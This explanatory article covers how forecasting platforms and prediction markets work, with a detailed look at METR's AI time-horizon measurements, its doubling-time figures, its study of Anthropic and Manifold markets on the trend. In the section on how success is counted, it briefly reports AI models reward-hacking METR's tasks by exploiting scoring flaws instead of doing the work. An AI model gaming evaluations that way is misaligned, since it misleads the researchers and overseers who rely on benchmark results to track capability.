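# Prediction markets and forecasting platforms as trackers of AI progress

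## How forecasting platforms produce a probability

A forecasting platform is a website that collects probabilities from many people on precisely worded questions about the future and publishes a combined forecast. Artificial intelligence is one of the subjects these platforms cover most closely, with questions on how long a task the best AI system will complete by a given date, how fast that length grows, and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means a system with the breadth of human ability, though each question defines it differently.

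The best-known platforms use one of two methods. On Metaculus, people state a probability and later receive a score for it. Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price can be read as the probability of that event. Manifold uses play money, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money.

### Scored forecasts on Metaculus

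Anyone can sign up to Metaculus, use a slider to enter a probability such as 35%, and change it at any time until the question closes. Forecasters don't buy or stake anything. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they compete for places on yearly accuracy leaderboards, medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes, and many take part simply because they enjoy it.

The headline figure on each Metaculus question is the community prediction, which is the median of each person's latest forecast, with newer forecasts given more weight. Metaculus illustrates this with an example that ignores the weights. Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins a day later at 20%, and the median drops to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, only 80% and 20% remain, and the median becomes 50%. If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the median of the three forecasts would still have been 60%,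 but their mean would have fallen from 53% to 47%. A single extreme forecast therefore has little effect on the median, but this also means that one person who knows something the others don't can hardly move it until the others change their forecasts.

Outdated forecasts are a problem on questions that stay open for years, as many AI questions do. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it, so a forecast on a ten-year question still stands for a year. Metaculus also excludes bots from the community prediction by default, and it hides the prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones. Until November 2024, it also maintained the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that weighted forecasters by their past performance. Older analyses often report both the Metaculus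 Prediction and the community prediction.

### Prices on prediction markets

A share that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't might cost 0.30. A trader who puts the chance at 45% expects to gain 0.15 on average by buying one. Her buying pushes the price up and shrinks the expected gain on each further share, until at 0.45 she has no reason to buy more. A trader who puts the chance at 20% has a reason to bet against the event, which pushes the price down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and it roughly summarizes what the traders think, with more weight on those who put in more money.

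How far one purchase moves the price depends on who takes the other side. On Manifold it is usually a program, an automated market maker, that stands ready to trade at any time. The program can turn 1 unit of money into one YES share and one NO share, because exactly one of the pair will pay 1. It keeps a pool of both. Manifold's *Maniswap* sets out the simplest formula for running such a pool, which comes from the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap and which Manifold modified for its own use. If the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, the program keeps the product y × n constant, and the probability is

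P = n / (y + n).

Suppose the pool starts with 3 YES shares and 2 NO shares. The product is 6 and the probability is 2/5, or 40%. A trader spends 1 on YES. The program adds one share of each kind, making 4 YES and 3 NO, and then gives the trader 2 YES shares to bring the product back to 6. The pool now holds 2 YES and 3 NO, so the probability has risen from 40% to 60%.

In a pool of 70 YES and 30 NO, the same formula gives a starting price of 0.30, and the trader who believed 45% can push it to 0.45 by spending about 11.5 units. She gets about 31 shares at an average price of 0.37. Her expected profit is about 2.4 units, roughly half of what it would have been if every share had cost 0.30. In a pool ten times as large, the same 11.5 units would have raised the price only to about 0.32. One person with a modest stake can therefore cause a 15-point jump, so the size of the pool matters when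 reading the chart.

Manifold's currency, mana, cannot be turned into cash. In Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems*, Scott Alexander describes play money as "a reputation system in disguise" because a large balance shows other users that its owner has traded well. Manifold's incentives are therefore closer to those of Metaculus than its shares and prices suggest.

Polymarket's prices come from its traders' offers rather than from such a program. Traders post these offers in an order book, a running list of what people will pay for a share and what others will accept. A new market has no price until, for example, one trader offers 0.60 for YES and another offers 0.40 for NO. Their combined 1 dollar becomes one YES share and one NO share. After that, the site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. With a bid of 0.34 and an asking price of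 0.40, it shows 37%, although a buyer would pay 0.40 and a seller would receive 0.34. If the gap is wider than 0.10, Polymarket shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be days old on a quiet market.

Real money gives people a stronger reason to correct a wrong price, but thin trading, stakes locked up for years and insider trading make it harder to read that price as a probability.

### Question forms and how to read a median

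A probability on any of these sites refers to a question's resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Only its administrators can resolve a public question, and they follow the criteria rather than the background text that accompanies them. If they can't establish what happened, they resolve the question as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case.

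AI questions come in three main forms, and a reader gets a median out of each in a different way.

Manifold's yes-or-no market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* at one point showed a 60% chance that an AI system would outperform the community before 2026. Under its criteria, if no system had done so by the deadline and no negative result had come out in the last quarter of 2025, the market would settle at its creator's confidence that an existing system could be made to do it. Traders were therefore betting partly on one person's later opinion, which is not apparent from the headline.

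A single question of this form gives the probability for only one deadline, so it doesn't give a median date. A probability of 30% by the end of 2028 means only that the median is later than that. Several deadlines can narrow the range. If the same event had a 45% probability by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2032 (the numbers are invented), the median would fall between those dates. Linear interpolation would put it about a third of the way between them, in the second half of 2031.

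**A set of ranges.** Here the question divides a quantity into bins and each bin has its own probability. Imagine a market on the length of task that the best AI system will complete at the end of a year:

| Length of task | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 hours | 20% | 20% |
| 16 to 32 hours | 35% | 55% |
| 32 to 64 hours | 30% | 85% |
| Over 64 hours | 15% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% in the second row, so the median lies between 16 and 32 hours, near the top of that range. Any more exact figure, such as 29 or 30 hours, depends on an assumption about how the probability is spread within the bin. The sum also needs checking, because Metaculus forecasters answer each part of a question group independently, and the probabilities may not add up to 100% even when only one part can come true. If they add up to 110%, a simple fix is to divide each by 1.1 before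 calculating the running total.

Forecasters can give a probability distribution over dates or numbers, which is the usual form for "when" questions on Metaculus, such as when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. Each forecaster shapes a curve with sliders, and the site shows the combined curve in two versions. On the density curve, the area between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. The cumulative curve gives the probability that the event happens before any chosen date, and the median is the date at which this curve crosses 50%. Metaculus also marks the dates at which it crosses 25% and 75%. Half of the probability lies between these two dates, so they show the crowd's uncertainty better than the median alone. Many questions also have an open upper bound, with a separate figure for the probability that the answer lies beyond the last date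 on the chart. If that figure exceeds 50%, the median lies beyond that date too.

### Scores and calibration

The most common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is the usual baseline for a forecaster with no information. Picking probabilities at random scores worse, at 0.33 on average.

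A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who says 70% for events that really do have a 70% chance has made no mistake, but will average 0.21. This dependence makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare, and researchers at Metaculus cite it in defence of their platform's record on AI.

Metaculus bases its users' scores on a different formula, the logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident errors heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. For numerical forecasts, the logarithmic score depends only on the height of the forecaster's density curve at the true value. The continuous ranked probability score uses the whole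 curve by treating the forecast as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts ("below 10?", "below 11?" and so on) and averaging their Brier scores.

All of these are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a platform asked whether a fair die will land on six and scored forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who answered 17%, the correct probability, would average 0.72, while someone who answered 5% would average 0.80, so the rule would reward exaggeration. On Metaculus's Baseline score, where 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100, a person who believes an event is 80% likely can expect +28 by saying so, +21 by saying 90%, and −34 by saying 99%. Metaculus averages these scores over the life of the question, so being right earlier leads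 to a higher score. It also computes a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a standard way to measure calibration by sorting forecasts into bins, perhaps five percentage points wide, and averaging the gap between forecast and frequency across the bins. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who answers 50% to every question in a set where half resolve yes is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts, so nobody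 can check it on a single question about when AGI will arrive, and a good record on questions that resolve soon is only indirect evidence about forecasts for the distant future.

### Markets, scored platforms, surveys and panels

Press reports tend to conflate four sources of forecasts about AI: prediction markets, scored platforms, open surveys and selected panels. In open surveys, organisers send a questionnaire to a whole field and report the answers they receive. In the best known, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform people. For selected panels, organisers choose members for their expertise or their record. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions specialists on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Other panels consist of superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Metaculus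 keeps a panel for paying clients, the Pro Forecasters, and normally asks that members have forecast on at least 75 resolved questions and have a year's experience.

| Source | Who answers | What a bad forecast costs | What the published figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Anyone who trades | Money or play money | The current price |
| Scored platform | Anyone who signs up | Points and rank | A median that favours recent forecasts |
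| Open survey | Whoever replies from a large field | Usually nothing | A summary of answers at one time |
| Selected panel | People chosen for expertise or record | Varies; some panels keep score | Usually a median of the members |

Even specialists confuse forecasting platforms with prediction markets. Lee and colleagues wrongly list Metaculus as a prediction market that runs on virtual currency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives the Metaculus median for AGI and then refers to "other prediction markets". It argues that such markets handle distant questions badly because a bettor's capital stays tied up until the question resolves. This is a fair objection to Polymarket, but Metaculus forecasters stake no capital. The weakness of Metaculus on distant questions is that forecasters have little reason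 to return to a question that will not produce a score for ten years.

In a busy real-money market, a price that doesn't move after a major AI release is some evidence that traders had expected the release, because anyone who disagreed with the price could have made money by trading. The Metaculus median moves only when enough people return to the page and change their forecasts, so a flat line may just mean that few people have updated.

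## What a capability doubling time measures, and how the reported figure shortened

Forecasting questions about the length of task that AI can complete are usually based on a chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. The chart plots this length for each AI model against the model's release date. The lengths have grown roughly exponentially, so the time they take to double, called the doubling time, is about the same from one minute to two as from one hour to two.

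METR first estimated the doubling time in March 2025, at about seven months. In January 2026 it published figures as short as 89 days, and press reports of its November 2026 update gave 3.6 months. AI progress has probably sped up, but comparing these figures directly overstates the change because they cover different years and different tasks.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. It takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. If it has no successful attempt for a task, it estimates the length. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR records which ones they complete.

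A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of completing it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% time horizon is h / 4^(1/β). For example, a hypothetical model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 has an 80% chance on tasks that take people 15 minutes, a 50% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on four-hour tasks.

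The hour in a one-hour time horizon is the time a person would take to do the task, and the model may finish in a few minutes. The figure also does not mean that the model could do half of the one-hour jobs in an office. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real jobs often involve other people, shifting goals and disagreement about whether the result is any good.

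The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. In a January post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Suppose the model above improves mainly on long tasks, and the new fit gives h = 90 minutes and β = 0.7. Its 50% horizon has risen by half, but its 80% horizon has dropped from 15 minutes to about 12. Forecasting the 80% horizon therefore also requires forecasting how steep the curve will be.

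The result also depends on what METR counts as success. Models sometimes reward-hack, meaning they exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. If a model solves four of ten long tasks, cheats on three and fails the other three, its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 57% if METR excludes the runs with cheating. METR (2026) changed or removed some tasks in its January release, Time Horizon 1.1, partly because they were easy to reward-hack.

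### From time horizons to a doubling time

To estimate the trend, METR takes the frontier models, those that set a new record when they came out, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their 50% horizons:

ln(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

doubling time = ln 2 / b

Taking the natural logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line with slope b. If the dates are in months, the logarithm rises by b each month. A doubling raises it by ln 2, or about 0.693, so the doubling time is ln 2 / b months.

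For example, in Time Horizon 1.1, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) has a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. The natural logarithms of these horizons are 1.25 and 5.37, and the models came out 29 months apart, so b is 4.11 / 29, or 0.142 per month. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.142, or about 4.9 months. METR's own line for models since 2023 is a little steeper, with a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months), because it uses all the record models, not just these two.

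Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth over a year. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year. At 131 days the factor is about 7, at 3.6 months it is 10, and at 89 days it is 17.

METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. This matters for markets that settle on the chart, because the best model in the world can be missing from it for months.

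### The years and tasks behind each figure

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR calculated doubling times from several starting years, on both the original tasks and the new ones.

| Record models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196 days in the top row is METR's familiar doubling time of seven months. It still held for the whole period on the day in January 2026 when METR published the 89-day figure. Both trend lines include 2024 and 2025, so the two figures don't show that progress more than doubled in speed between March 2025 and January 2026.

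Most of the fall from 196 to 89 days comes from starting the trend line later. With the original tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time to 109 days, and the new tasks shorten it by another 20. In doublings per year, the rate rises from 1.9 to 3.3 and then to 4.1, so the later start accounts for about two thirds of the increase and the new tasks for one third.

If horizons had grown at a constant rate, lines fitted from different starting years would have the same slope, apart from noise. The shorter doubling times for recent years are therefore evidence that growth sped up. But a line that starts in 2024 is fitted to fewer models. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and none for the doubling time since 2024.

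The new tasks shortened the doubling time for a different reason. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made the trend line steeper, although the models themselves were the same. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and accepts that it is now measuring a slightly different quantity. It also moved its tests to new software, but this affected the results much less.

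The 2019 row is a poor test of the new tasks because METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on them and reused the old estimates.

### Did growth really speed up?

Even on a fixed set of tasks, a steeper line shows faster growth in ability only if each doubling of task length is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by fitting a flexible curve relating a task's difficulty to the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

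Record-setting models crossed that easy stretch mostly in 2024. METR gives a horizon of 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning model", released in December 2024. Some of that year's rapid growth may therefore come from an easy part of the scale, which weakens the case for a sudden acceleration then. The record doubled three more times in the 11 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is about as fast as in 2024, but on tasks where Fithian finds each doubling harder, so his result strengthens the case for a sudden acceleration in 2025.

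One proposed cause of the shorter doubling time is reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for solving problems. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could raise their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but once it is a large part, that spending can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

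If this is right, the acceleration should be strongest where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning works best there. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. It did not find the same acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

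METR has also published time horizons for other kinds of tasks, with similar trends. A critic writing in Transformer doesn't accept these as independent confirmation, because adding more benchmarks will not cancel out the errors they share. Many of the task times are annotators' guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks.

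### Too few long tasks

Fitting a success curve requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks, so few tasks were left to show where their success rates would fall. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the rest.

The confidence intervals are correspondingly wide. In Time Horizon 1.1, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR estimated 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, twice the record set two months earlier, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. Lee reports that David Rein, who works at METR, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy", and concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical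 artefact.

Choices in the analysis also matter more when there are few hard tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. This lengthens the doubling time, but by a much smaller percentage. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. Lowering the last point by 20% removes about a third of one doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by about 4%, from 89 days to 93.

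METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

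Faisal compares this with a doubling time of four months on the original chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, makes the same comparison. But METR's original figure was seven months, and four months is close to its January figure for models since 2023. Whether growth appears to have sped up depends on which figure is used for comparison, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is shorter than the 131 days for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. The task set had also gained new tasks, so the November figure is good evidence that growth was still fast but poor evidence that it had sped up since January. It doesn't show the slowdown predicted in *METR Time Horizons* either, although a line fitted to several years of records would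 be slow to reveal one.

Models performed less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the addition of such tasks and said he was not surprised that models fall short on them. The horizon of one working week therefore describes tasks with checkable answers, and METR's results suggest that it does not apply to work that takes judgement.

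### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

If all of METR's human times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor. On a logarithmic scale, this would move the line up by a fixed amount without changing its slope. The doubling time would be wrong only if the factor grew or shrank with task length.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on 29 November by a pseudonymous member of the online forum LessWrong, tests how much this matters. It allows for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks where nobody succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons changed much more. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical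 difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have had stronger people do the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's. The published data don't show whether this happened, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

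So a forecast of how fast horizons grow is better supported than a forecast that a model will reach a specific number of hours. The outcome of a market on whether the next model will pass 40 hours could depend on how METR treats failed human attempts, even if everyone agrees on the trend.

Even a well-measured slope isn't enough to predict how the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another independent analysis, fitted four differently shaped trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A single doubling time assumes one of these shapes, the straight line, so any arrival date for general AI calculated from it depends on that assumption too.

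### METR's study of Anthropic

Studying public models can't reveal whether AI is already speeding up the research behind the next ones, because companies have better systems that they haven't released. So four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

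The study's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It does not use time horizons. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

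Index points can be roughly converted into time horizons. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user dprkay, puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. If points on the two indexes are equivalent, the horizon would double nearly six times a year, or about once every two months. At the earlier rate of about 15 points a year, it would double every four months. But the rule comes from models with much shorter horizons, and nobody has measured Anthropic's unreleased models on METR's chart.

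The factor of 1.9 also depends on those unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and the figure rose when METR added newer internal models. dprkay replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump at Claude Mythos, a larger type of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If so, Anthropic has still sped up, but part of the measured acceleration is a single jump that may not happen again.

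METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, is not the cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. Naam is less convinced. He notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can increase its spending on many things besides training compute.

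Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, told readers the debate needs far more and better evidence.

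The published part supports the claim that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since late 2025. The claim that AI caused most of this rests largely on METR's judgement. METR adds that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

### Real work inside AI companies

Naam makes the broadest objection, arguing that the chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their researchers actually gave to AI agents. At an 80% success rate, he finds a time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the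 Google figure.

These multiples compare real work with an extrapolation, because Naam derives the chart's figures from scores on a capability index. Part of the gap also arises because METR's task lengths are for a skilled programmer without special knowledge of the problem. An expert who knows the field may finish up to ten times as fast, as both METR and Naam acknowledge. If the full factor of ten applies, messier tasks and other causes would account for a remaining gap of about three or four times, which is still large but much smaller than 33 or 41.

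Naam's second claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has success rates for two bands of task length:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates don't look like stagnation. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two figures, with each band placed at its logarithmic midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, a little slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon from the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success on long tasks improved so much that the curve flattened, the effect METR warned about in its 80% figures.

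This calculation is crude because it uses two points per month and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than either band, so the 80% figures in particular could be well off. But it shows that the same data can support a claim of steady growth or of near-stagnation, depending on the success rate a writer picks. Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for people who want to hand over work without checking it, but the 50% figure is at least as relevant for research in which someone can check the result and try again.

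Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. In one breakdown by OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The average can change when researchers give agents a different mix of tasks, even if the agents stay the same.

Whether the gap is growing matters more to a forecaster than how large it is. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would reach any given task length about 18 months after the chart does. If the task length for real work also doubles more slowly, the delay grows with every doubling, and no fixed correction to the chart will give the right date.

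## Markets on the length of tasks AI can do

Manifold's users run several play-money markets that settle based on METR's chart. Some are about the longest time horizon METR will report by a certain date, and others are about how fast the horizon doubles. METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and again in November, so each market's outcome depends heavily on how its rules handle these changes.

### The doubling time in 2026

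The market with the most detailed rules is Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which had 63 traders by 8 March 2026. It copies a question from a survey run by the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey closed on 25 January 2026. Its participants answered before METR published Time Horizon 1.1 or measured Claude Opus 4.6, while traders on Manifold could react to both.

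The market resolves based on the doubling time as of 31 December 2026. The judge takes the latest model to set a time-horizon record and every other record-setting model released in the 12 months before it. He then fits a line by ordinary least squares and calculates the doubling time from its slope the same way METR does.

The 12-month period ends on the release date of the latest record model, which may be long before 31 December. One trader calculated that if METR published nothing after Opus 4.6, seven record models would count, most of them from 2025, and the market would settle at 3.7 months.

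This rule makes the timing of a record as important as its size. Claude Opus 4.5, from late November 2025, has a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January tasks. Suppose the only later record is a model with a 20-hour horizon, 1.9 doublings higher. If that model comes out in late June 2026, the doubling time is 7 / 1.9, or about 3.7 months. If it comes out in late November, the doubling time is 12 / 1.9, or about 6.3 months. A trader who expected a horizon of 19 to 24 hours by the end of the year asked whether the doubling time could still fall in any of the market's ranges. Another trader replied that it more or less could, though some ranges were much less likely.

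On 8 March 2026 the prices were as follows (the table combines some of the longer ranges).

| Doubling time | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 18% | 18% |
| 3 to 3.5 months | 18% | 36% |
| 3.5 to 4 months | 17% | 53% |
| 4 to 4.5 months | 17% | 70% |
| 4.5 to 5 months | 8% | 78% |
| 5 to 6 months | 10% | 88% |
| 6 to 7 months | 6% | 94% |
| Over 7 months | 5% | 99% |

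The running total passes 50% in the third row. If the probability is spread evenly within that row's range, the median doubling time is about 3.9 months, which would multiply the horizon by about 8 in a year. The middle half of the probability runs from about 3.2 to 4.8 months, which correspond to 13-fold and 6-fold growth a year.

The median was close to the 3.7 months that the existing records already implied. One trader complained that people were assuming the doubling time would stay the same, although it had been getting shorter. But a much shorter doubling time would have required very long horizons. Another trader calculated that a three-month doubling time would require a model with a horizon of about 85 hours by late November 2026, four doublings from Opus 4.5. The January update had made a short doubling time in 2026 a little harder to reach by raising the scores of the late-2025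 models. On METR's original tasks, where Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, about 77 hours would have been enough.

A few people could move these prices a lot. Early on, a user called jim, who estimated the current doubling time at 2.86 months, offered to buy "under 3 months" at 7%. A user called Bayesian spent 12,000 mana taking the other side, more than a quarter of the roughly 41,000 mana traded in the market by March. An open offer holds the price until someone fills it, so for a while the 7% mainly reflected a disagreement between two people.

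### The judge's discretion and the November tasks

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has the final say on how the question settles. He also settled the questions in the 2025 survey and chose its scoring method, so he kept his name off the leaderboard.

Lifland has discretion over which results count. An AI system can use tools and supporting software, but it cannot have a systematic advantage over the people who did the same tasks, such as submitting many answers and having an automatic grader pick the best one. If a model's training data contained the test material and this substantially raised its score, he can adjust or disqualify the result. He can also include a model released in 2026 that METR did not measure until 2027. This could decide the outcome, because METR often publishes late.

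The AI also may not use more computing power than a person's wages for the same work would buy. If the AI solves six questions on a ten-question test, the judge first adds up what it would cost to have people solve the six cheapest questions. If that total is $250 and the most expensive of the six costs $100, the judge then adds $100 for each of the four questions the AI failed, which makes the AI's budget for the whole test $650.

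The most important decision is whether METR's new task set replaces the old one. Under the market's rules, it does if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as hard as old tasks of the same length. Difficulty is hard to compare because the November update includes much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, open-ended ones.

The longer tasks are less of a problem, because the old set has few long tasks to compare them with, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The open-ended tasks could be a bigger obstacle, because models did badly on the ones that required judgement. If METR includes these in the time horizon, a new two-hour task may well be harder for AI than an old one. The condition is easier to meet if METR reports them separately.

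Fithian found that length was an uneven guide to difficulty even within the old set, so Lifland can't reasonably demand an exact match. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a set grows to include longer tasks. The November post by Kinniment and colleagues has appendices on how METR estimated difficulty and on time-horizon diagnostics, which are the obvious place to look for evidence on the market's condition. Another check would be whether the same model succeeds equally often on old and new tasks of the same length.

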